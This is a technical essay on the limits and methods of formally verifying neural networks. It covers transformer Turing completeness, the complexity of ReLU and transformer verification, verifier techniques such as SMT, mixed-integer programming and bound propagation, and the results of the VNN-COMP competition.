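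Cui and colleagues argue that results like these do not make any one transformer Turing-complete, because a longer input requires a model with a longer context window or more precise numbers. They compare this with logic circuits. For any program with a time limit and any input length, there is a circuit that gives the same answers on inputs of that length, but no single circuit is universal because longer inputs need a different one. The proofs similarly describe a family of transformers, and a developer deploys only one member of that family.

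### Memory outside the network

Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a dictionary that stores values under names and has no size limit. He did not modify the model. He used this system to simulate U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols. In each cycle, a short program fetches the prompt for the machine's current state, inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape and sends the result to the model. The program then finds and stores the assignments in the model's reply, which give the symbol to write, the direction to move and the prompt to use next.

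Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state treats both symbols alike, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tested all 29 with the model set to always choose the most probable token, and the model replied correctly to each. As long as the same prompt always leads to the same reply, the system will simulate U₁₅,₂ correctly for any number of steps.

The model needed very little ability for this. Schuurmans could not get it to handle "if–then–else" reliably and had to use "if–then" instead, and some other models failed altogether. The model was in effect a table with 29 rows, which a few lines of code could replace. The system as a whole is universal because the dictionary is unlimited.

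In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini removed the dictionary and the program that parsed the replies. Their model reads a small piece at the front of a string of any length, and its output is added to the far end, where the model will reach it later. In ordinary generation, the model never again reads text that has left its context window. They translated U₁₅,₂ into 2,027 rules for rewriting such a string and found a prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly.

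Schuurmans and colleagues describe the result as universal computation "without external intervention", but something still has to store the string, which must be able to grow without limit. Of the 2,027 rules, 2,011 add one symbol for each symbol that the window leaves behind, which keeps the string's length constant. The other 16 add two, lengthening the string. The paper proves that a system of this type is not universal if it adds only one symbol per step, because it can never use more memory than its input takes up.

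### One fixed model

Cui and colleagues generalize these observations. They describe a deployed system as a fixed transformer, a rule for choosing the next token, and a context manager, which decides what goes into the window when the text no longer fits. When the first two are held constant, the system's computational power depends on the context manager.

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that replaces earlier text with a summary. A system that handles long texts only in this way has constant memory, however long its input is. So for any such system, there is an input length beyond which it cannot reliably check whether two strings are identical or whether a binary sum is correct. A context manager that adds new tokens to the end of a queue, one at a time, gives the system memory proportional to the length of its input. One that can read from and write to an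 unlimited store can make the system Turing-complete.

In the extreme case, the context manager can run Python code, and Cui and colleagues point out that the system is then Turing-complete whatever the transformer is like. This is true of most of today's coding agents. It would also be true of an agent whose network had random weights, at least in the sense that its tools can run any program, so we can infer almost nothing about a network from the fact that its agent is Turing-complete.

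Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, even when they allow the transformer to read inputs of any length. They prove that a single transformer of fixed precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on all inputs, even with a chain of thought, so it is not Turing-complete. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, but the transformer has only limited means of telling them apart. At fixed precision, the numbers that mark a token's position eventually repeat, and the attention weight on some tokens becomes so small that it rounds to zero.

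Unlimited precision does not necessarily make a transformer Turing-complete. For a transformer with L layers and an input of n tokens, Qiao and colleagues show that changing any one token except the last changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In arithmetic, changing a single digit can change the answer, so on long enough inputs the transformer cannot score the right token above the others by any fixed margin. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision can be Turing-complete if the margin may shrink. That question does not affect deployed models, whose precision is fixed.

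They also prove that an agent becomes universal when it combines fixed-precision transformers with unlimited memory and a few simple tools. In an experiment, three models evaluated expressions with up to 30 arithmetic operations, either in a single reply or as agents that carried out one operation per cycle. On the longest expressions, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. But 30 operations fit easily into any current model's context window, so the experiment measured the models' reliability and did not come near the limit in the theorem.

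### The forward pass, the loop and the agent

Even given these results, a forward pass is not Turing-complete. With a fixed context window, it is a bounded calculation with finitely many possible inputs, so every precise question about its outputs is decidable.

The generation loop can in principle run forever, but it has only finitely many states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes it as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Here the state is the content of the window. Each new token is added at the end, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. A vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens allow about T^K states, the count given in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026). With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 200,000 tokens, that is 100,000^200,000, or 10^1,000,000. Partly full windows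 add about 0.001% to the total.

Rice's theorem does not apply to the loop, whether it always picks the most probable token or picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the first case, each state has exactly one successor, so by the earlier argument about finite computers, a loop that has not stopped after about 10^1,000,000 steps never will. In the second case, a finite calculation could produce the exact probability that the loop ever prints a given password.

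No computer could carry out such a calculation by listing the states. One that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* points out that most sequences of tokens are not valid language, and that only a small number of tokens, b, can plausibly follow any given text. If b were 10, the count would fall to about 10^200,004, which is still far too many to list. A verifier also could not safely ignore the implausible sequences, because an attacker could type them.

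Random sampling raises a separate problem for claims that a model never produces a certain text. The last step of a transformer, called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, at least before rounding. A loop that samples from all the tokens can therefore produce any text, so the claim that it never prints a password is false whatever the weights are. Developers often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens, in which case the claim can be true but is not guaranteed. Without that restriction, it is more useful to determine how small the probability of printing the password is.

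An agent that can write files and read them back can use its storage as memory. Computer scientists treat laptops as universal even though their memory is finite, because their design doesn't depend on a particular disk size. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can rent more storage when it runs out. Someone could ask it to run the Goldbach search described earlier, and no procedure can predict the outcome of every such request. A storage quota makes the agent a finite system again, with even more states than the loop. A time limit on every task also ensures that each one ends.

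The network an analyst would inspect computes a finite function. An agent that uses the network can be universal, but its universality comes from its storage and tools. The argument that neural networks are universal, and that Rice's theorem therefore prevents anyone from certifying them, confuses the network with the agent.

### What a universal machine will never do

Some properties of a universal machine can be guaranteed. A table with 30 entries completely describes the universal machine U₁₅,₂, and most entries specify a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. A reader can understand the whole table in an afternoon. Its only symbols are 0 and 1, so the machine will never write a 2, whatever program it runs.

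The table also supports a less obvious guarantee. The machine starts in state A and halts only in state J, when it reads a 1. Only one route leads to J:

1. In state G, on reading 0, the machine writes 0, moves left and enters state H.
2. In state H, on reading 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters state I.
3. In state I, on reading 1, it writes 1, moves left and enters state J.

No other entry in the table leads to H, I or J. So if the machine halts, it halts on the first of four cells that read 1, 1, 1, 0 from left to right. This holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, and reading the table is enough to prove it. But no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether the machine will halt.

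The transition table of U₁₅,₂ is a complete account of its mechanism, so when Noetic Engines rules out a complete account of universal systems, it cannot mean an account of mechanism. If interpretability researchers ever understood an agent this fully, they still could not predict the result of every program a user might give it, but they could prove many things about what it will never do.

The guarantee about the four cells also holds for Schuurmans's system, even though nobody fully understands the 540-billion-parameter model inside it. The surrounding program only ever sends the model 29 prompts, and Schuurmans checked the model's reply to each one. His check was dynamic analysis, but it amounts to a proof because no other inputs can occur, again assuming that the same prompt always produces the same reply.

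A generation loop can have a similar guarantee by design. Before choosing each token, the program sets the probability of a forbidden token to zero, a step known as masking. The loop will then never emit that token, for any prompt and any weights, even if the loop is part of a universal agent. An analyst can verify this by reading a few lines of code, without analyzing the network.

Masking gives a certain but narrow guarantee. A model that cannot emit the token "password" may still spell the word out from shorter tokens. The program can also block any token that would complete the word, but the model could write it backwards, translate it, or write code that prints it when someone else runs it. If the agent's storage is unlimited, what it will do with an arbitrary program also remains undecidable. Masking controls only which symbols the model emits. Most of what people want to know about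 a language model concerns what those symbols mean and what happens when someone acts on them, and guarantees about that usually depend on the weights.

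## How hard is verification where it is decidable?

A question with finitely many cases is always decidable, but there may be too many cases to check. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only submit inputs must try every input in the worst case. A verifier that reads the weights can sometimes do much better, as in the earlier algebra for the small network that computes the larger of two numbers. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, sets limits on how much better such a verifier can do in general.

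Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. These problems make up the class P. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A very large Sudoku grid, for example, may be hard to fill in but is easy to check once someone has. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, though most computer scientists believe that none does.

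### A logic puzzle inside a network

The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It starts from a formula such as this one:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Each bracket is a clause with three parts, each a variable or its negation. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting *a* to true and the other three variables to false works. Four variables allow only 16 choices, but 300 variables allow about 2 × 10^90.

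In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) used 3-SAT to argue that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The exact problem, called reachability, is to decide whether any input that satisfies one given set of linear inequalities makes the network produce an output that satisfies another. If the second set describes the outputs that a specification forbids, the network violates the specification when the answer is yes and meets it when the answer is no.

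To turn the formula into a network, let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. The first clause becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The other two clauses become 1 − max(0, a + c − b − 1) and 1 − max(0, b − c − d). If every input is 0 or 1, the three results add up to 3 exactly when the formula is true.

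But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, then "not a" is ½ as well, the three parts of each clause add up to 1½, and every clause comes out as 1. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution. The network therefore needs a way to detect values in between. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

|x − ½| − ½ = max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) − ½

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and negative when x lies between them. The reachability question is then whether some input makes this expression 0 for all four variables and also makes the clauses add up to 3. The answer is "yes" exactly when the formula has a solution. Building the network takes only a few operations per variable and clause, so a fast algorithm for reachability would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

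Katz and colleagues originally used a different detector, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for some small ε, and accepted any input for which it was at most ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test, including ½, so the original construction would have made every formula appear solvable. The detector |x − ½| − ½ is Sälzer and Lange's correction. Katz and colleagues fixed the error differently in an extended version of their paper, and the theorem still holds.

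### One hidden layer is enough

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an even simpler construction, with one hidden layer and one output. For the formula above, it gives

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + c − b − 1) − max(0, b − c − d)

When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, each of the first four terms is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only if its variable is 0 or 1. The last three terms lower the output whenever a clause fails. The output therefore reaches 2 only at a solution of the formula. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) is a solution and gives 2, while (1, 0, 1, 0) breaks the second clause and gives 1.

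Verifying that this network's output stays below 2 for all inputs between 0 and 1 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution. The network has only eleven hidden units, and the specification is as simple as the earlier one that an output stays below 15. Verification can be hard even when a network is not deep.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even if all weights and biases come from a set of three values, one negative, one positive and zero. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness for one hidden layer and one output to any threshold and any set of inputs that contains an open region. Checking a tiny neighbourhood around one picture is therefore no easier in the worst case.

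Removing the ReLUs makes verification easier. The network then computes a single weighted sum plus a constant, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions become linear programs. Solving a linear program means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which algorithms can do in polynomial time.

### Counting the switches

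Proving NP-completeness also requires showing that reachability is in NP. The obvious candidate for a short proof of a "yes" answer is an input that produces the forbidden output, since anyone can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange object that Katz and colleagues gave no reason why such an input should have a short description, since a real number can have infinitely many digits.

The proof instead uses the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, which takes only one bit per unit. Once this pattern is fixed, each ReLU becomes either a plain weighted sum or zero, and a linear program can determine whether any input fits the pattern and gives the forbidden output. It also follows that if a violating input exists, one with a short description exists, so the original argument works after all.

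This proof also gives an algorithm that solves one linear program for each pattern. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k patterns. If k has a fixed bound, so does 2^k, and Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is then solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With 20 ReLUs, the algorithm has to solve about a million linear programs, which is manageable, but with 300 it has to solve about 2 × 10^90, so it is useless in practice unless it can skip almost all of them.

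A small number of inputs also limits the number of patterns. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 1,000 lines divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 2.7 × 10^23. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that enumerating these regions by brute force is essentially optimal in how running time depends on the number of inputs. The paper also shows that small weights and sparse connections do not help, even with a single hidden layer.

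Because finding a violation is NP-complete, a network that violates its specification always has a short proof of the violation, though that proof may be hard to find. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a network complies, and most complexity theorists believe that some compliant networks have no such proof. The earlier search for programs that print a password has a similar imbalance, but in the finite case a verifier can always confirm compliance given enough time.

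### Prompts of any length

The results so far concern networks with a fixed number of inputs. A transformer can in principle read texts of any length, which makes some questions much harder. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a given transformer outputs 1, meaning "accept", for any text. They consider encoders, which read a whole text and produce one verdict, as a spam filter does. Many specifications reduce to this problem. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a permitted value, one can check whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

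With unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable, even though a forward pass always finishes. The proof uses tiling puzzles, whose rules limit which tiles may lie side by side and which may lie one above the other. A row of tiles can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment, and the rules can force the next row to represent the tape one step later. Sälzer and colleagues build a four-layer transformer that reads a text as a list of tiles. Two layers compute the row and column of each tile, a third uses attention to compare neighbouring tiles, and the last combines the results. The transformer accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can determine for every puzzle whether a solution exists.

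The transformer in this proof only has to check the complete record of a Turing machine's run, which is included in the text. This takes much less computing power than running the machine. Questions about all texts can therefore be undecidable even when a single forward pass has limited power. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

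Whether a transformer accepts any text becomes decidable at fixed precision. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for transformers whose position codes eventually repeat, as any codes with a fixed number of bits must. Such a transformer can make only a limited number of distinctions, so parts of a very long accepted text can be cut without making the transformer reject it. Therefore, if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size.

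That still leaves a huge search. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the position codes can be arbitrary. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time. Complexity theorists have proved, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem.

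Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a stronger result in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* for unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each attention step copies information from only the highest-scoring position. Checking whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Checking whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. Guaranteeing that a smaller model behaves identically to the large model it replaces is a problem of this kind.

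The proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long count. For example, a text might count from 0000 to 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a letter after each number. To check the count, attention only has to compare each number's four digits with those of the previous number. Each extra digit doubles the length of the text but enlarges the transformer only slightly. Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such counts in rows to construct transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is about 10^308. No feasible test would find an accepted text, so the transformer would appear to reject everything.

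It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. Practical transformers use softmax, which spreads attention over many positions. Sälzer and colleagues prove hardness for hardmax, which attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and leave softmax open. Bergsträßer and colleagues report a 2026 proof of undecidability for softmax, but it assumes unbounded precision. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) notes that unique-hard-attention transformers can do everything that bounded-precision softmax transformers can do, and more. Verification may therefore be easier for the softmax transformers.

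A context window also excludes texts with 10^308 symbols. Sälzer and colleagues show that if prompts are limited to n tokens, the problem is in NP, because a single forward pass is enough to check a violating prompt. For sufficiently expressive transformers, it is NP-complete. This result assumes that a window of 200,000 tokens adds 200,000 to the size of the problem. If the window adds only six, for the digits in "200,000", the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Verifying a deployed model's forward pass is therefore closer in difficulty to verifying the eleven-unit network than to solving an undecidable problem, though on a far larger scale.

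### A finite version of Rice's theorem

Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan looked for a counterpart of Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates with n input bits and one output bit. A circuit has only 2^n inputs, so all its semantic properties are decidable, and the counterpart has to be about how hard they are to decide.

A counting property depends only on how many of the 2^n inputs produce a 1, such as "none of them", "exactly 17" or "an even number". According to Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Borchert and Stephan proved that every non-trivial counting property is hard for UP, the class of NP problems for which each "yes" answer has exactly one proof. A version of factoring whole numbers belongs to UP, so a fast algorithm for even one of these properties would also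 factor large numbers quickly. Hemaspaandra and Rothe strengthen the theorem to cover problems that allow more than one proof, up to a fixed limit.

The theorem also applies to ReLU networks, because they can imitate circuits. If x and y are 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". A fast method for counting how many inputs of 0s and 1s make a network produce a particular output would therefore also work for circuits.

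But the analogy with Rice's theorem is incomplete, because some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits are easy to check. For example, a single run shows whether a circuit outputs 1 when every input is 0. No algorithm can decide the corresponding property for all programs, since a program may run forever on that input. The counting properties are hard because they depend on the circuit's output for every possible combination of inputs.

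### Finding the part that matters

Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" differently, for a part of a trained network that accounts for some behaviour. Ideally, they would find the smallest part that gives the same answers as the whole network. Adding one unit to the eleven-unit network shows that this can be as hard as 3-SAT. The new unit takes the network's output y and computes max(0, y − 1). If we consider only inputs that are 0 or 1, y is 2 minus the number of false clauses, so the new output is 1 at a solution and 0 everywhere else.

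If a formula has no solution, the network built from it in this way always outputs 0, and the smallest part that matches the whole network contains no units. If the formula has a solution, that part contains at least one unit. A method that always finds the smallest matching part would therefore solve 3-SAT. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of this search are intractable for feedforward networks, including some that require only an approximate answer.

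Researchers can check each candidate part with little computation by comparing it with the whole network on a sample of inputs. However, this doesn't establish whether the two agree on other inputs, and the number of candidate parts still doubles with each unit added to the network.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

All these theorems concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast verifier fails on some networks, but these need not be networks that anyone would train. Even for 3-SAT, the worst case can be much harder than the formulas that arise in practice. Engineers who check chip designs routinely use programs called SAT solvers, which often finish quickly on formulas with millions of variables.

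A formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. The statement that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes, with no two sharing, takes only 420 variables and is obviously false. Yet to refute statements of this kind, the form of reasoning behind most SAT solvers needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Formulas from chip design seem to be easier because engineers build chips from modules with limited connections. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network this way, so there is less reason to expect them to have a structure that makes verification easier.

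Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on trained networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It handled networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe substantial progress on feedforward networks since then but consider verifying transformers largely out of reach.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. This suggests that hard networks do not depend on a precise choice of weights that a little randomness would disrupt. By contrast, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, takes exponential time on some carefully constructed problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that it is fast on average after small random changes to the numbers. Training changes weights in a far from random way, so it could still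 produce networks that are easier to verify.

Some questions about a trained network are hard whatever its weights are. Suppose a language model has learned to check solutions to 3-SAT. It receives a formula and a true or false value for each variable, and replies "correct" if the values satisfy the formula. To verify that it never replies "correct" for a particular formula, a verifier must show that the formula has no solution. The better a model is at checking answers to hard problems, the more such questions there are about it.

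Few people would need a guarantee about that particular reply, and the same model could satisfy other specifications that are easy to prove, so the difficulty depends on the specification as well as the network. For the specifications that matter in practice, nobody has proved whether training produces networks that are easy or hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests using training techniques or special architectures that guarantee efficient verification.

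## How do neural network verifiers work, and what have they proved?

Theory leaves open whether trained networks are hard to verify, so the best evidence comes from running verifiers on them. A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a specification. It returns a proof that the network meets the specification on every allowed input or a counterexample (an allowed input on which the network violates the specification), or it gives no answer within the time limit. Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 13 verifiers that competed in Lisbon in July 2026 and reports their results.

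A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods work:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the distance of x from zero. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires y to be at most 1. The network obviously meets this specification, but a verifier has to prove it by a method that also works for networks with thousands of units.

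### Exact encodings

One approach is to write the network, the allowed inputs and the negation of the specification as constraints, then use a general-purpose solver to check whether any numbers satisfy all of them. If none do, the network meets its specification. Here the constraints are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = h₁ + h₂ and y > 1, plus a choice between two cases for each hidden unit. For the first unit, either x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, or x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0.

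Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handle this mixture of logical choices and arithmetic. If only the first unit is on, y equals x, and if only the second is on, y equals −x. Neither value can exceed 1. The other two combinations are possible only when x is 0, and then y is 0 too. Every case contradicts y > 1, so the proof is complete. All these constraints belong to linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide every statement. Bollig bases a specification language for networks on this logic.

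A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of "on" and "off" settings, so a solver must avoid checking them one by one. Reluplex, the 2017 method by Katz and colleagues, lets a unit temporarily break its rule, tries to repair it, and considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, borrows a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of settings leads to a contradiction, it records the settings responsible and never tries them together again.

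Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a switch, a, that must be either 0 or 1. For the first unit, the constraints are:

h₁ ≥ 0
h₁ ≥ x
h₁ ≤ a
h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a

The second and fourth constraints force h₁ to equal x when a is 1, and the first and third force h₁ to equal 0 when a is 0. Commercial solvers are good at problems of this type, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, warn that these solvers may use shortcuts that make the verifier unsound.

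### Bounding the values

Bound propagation avoids the choices by computing limits on each value, layer by layer. Its simplest form uses intervals. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This takes only about as much work as two forward passes. The bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1, because the calculation ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1 for the same x. The same problem arose with the network that computes the larger of two numbers.

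Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2. By symmetry, h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

because the x cancels out. This proves the specification without considering any cases. The mixed-integer constraints lead to the same line if the switch may take any value between 0 and 1. In that case h₁ can be as large as the smaller of a and x + 1 − a, which is greatest when a is (x + 1)/2.

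For lower bounds, the verifier can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all such lines stay on or below the graph of max(0, x). If it picks slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, then h₁ ≥ x and h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. If it picks slope ½ for both, then h₁ ≥ x/2 and h₂ ≥ −x/2, so y is at least 0, which is the best possible bound. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) step by step to improve the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a poor choice can make the verifier less useful but not unsound.

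Other verifiers, such as CORA and PyRAT, describe the possible values as a geometric shape called a zonotope. They write each value as a weighted sum of shared unknowns. Since max(0, x) always lies between x/2 and x/2 + ½ in this range, they can write

h₁ = x/2 + ¼ + e₁/4
h₂ = −x/2 + ¼ + e₂/4

where e₁ and e₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The sum is y = ½ + e₁/4 + e₂/4, which lies between 0 and 1. Again x cancels because both expressions refer to the same x.

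### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each part separately. Suppose we split the example at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so even the interval method gives y ≤ 1. The other half works the same way, with h₁ and h₂ swapped. Branch and bound repeats this step, splitting only the parts it has not yet proved, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

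The 3-SAT network from the previous section shows why splitting can be unavoidable. Verifying that its output stays below 2 means proving that a formula with four variables has no solution. For each variable, the network contains a term such as |a − ½|, a shifted version of our example, which linear relaxation bounds only by ½. When all four variables are ½, the four terms are 0, but the relaxation allows them to add up to 2. No clause lowers the output at that point, because every clause passes. The relaxation therefore gives an upper bound of 2 for every such formula, including those with no solution, so it can never certify that the output stays below 2.

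Splitting at a = ½ removes this looseness for one variable, because |a − ½| is a straight line on each side and reaches ½ only when a is 0 or 1. The verifier therefore checks "a is false" and "a is true" separately. In the worst case, it may need a separate case for every combination of truth values, which is the exponential growth we would expect from the NP-completeness results.

Splitting the input range works well for networks with a handful of inputs. For an image with 3,072 colour values, halving every range once would create 2^3,072 parts, so verifiers usually split on the hidden units instead. One branch assumes that a unit is on and the other that it is off. Once every unit is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, so this method is complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time.

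The verifier also has to use each branch's assumption when it computes bounds. In the branch where the second unit is off, x cannot be negative, and y is at least x. A verifier that still allows x anywhere between −1 and 1 would prove only that y ≥ −1. Because x is not negative, subtracting a positive multiple of it from the lower bound leaves the bound valid, so y ≥ x − βx for any positive β. Setting β = 1 gives y ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN, which runs on a graphics processor, uses this technique (the β in its name) to add the assumptions to its bounds.

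A verifier doesn't need to split on a unit that the bounds already show to be always on or always off. Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer of these stable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. So the difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the network represents its function.

### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

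The networks from the ACAS Xu prototype, which Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex, became the standard test case. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

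The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 instances, each combining a network, a property and a time limit. Verification originally took between a few seconds and several days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some of these counterexamples may concern properties that Katz and colleagues first intended for only some of the networks, so they do not necessarily reveal faults in the prototype.

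*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 25 benchmarks, or groups of related instances, of which 16 formed the regular track. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in that track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample.

In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers. The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and six more benchmarks made up an extended track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in the regular track, or about 94%. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied considerably between benchmarks:

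| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve (controllers) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collins (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
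| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

We can't infer from the overall figure of 94% how likely a verifier is to succeed on a new network. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. The people who propose benchmarks also choose their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for instance, leaves out images for which a simple linear relaxation already gives a proof.

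One entry, SuperSimple, first searches for a counterexample by starting from an allowed input and repeatedly changing it to move the output towards a forbidden one. If that fails, it uses linear relaxation to try to prove that no counterexample exists, but it never splits the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The winner's advantage therefore lies mostly in proving that no counterexample exists, where branch and bound helps most.

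Even with branch and bound, verifiers can't settle some properties in the time allowed. Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, or about 5%. For one network, the timeout rate was 14%. A competition benchmark built from these networks deliberately includes many hard cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances.

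Four of the six networks in the same tests classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When every colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, the best of these four has a certified accuracy of 66%, meaning that it classifies that share of the test photographs correctly and provably still does under every such change. Its ordinary accuracy is 84%. When the changes may be up to 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35%. The network is wrong or not robust on some of the uncertified photographs, so most of the gap does not come from the verifier running out of time.

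### When verifiers disagree

Nobody knows the right answer for most instances in advance. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the supposed counterexample to check whether it violates the specification. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A verifier therefore gains points on average by guessing whenever the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right, so the penalty does not ensure that every reported proof is valid.

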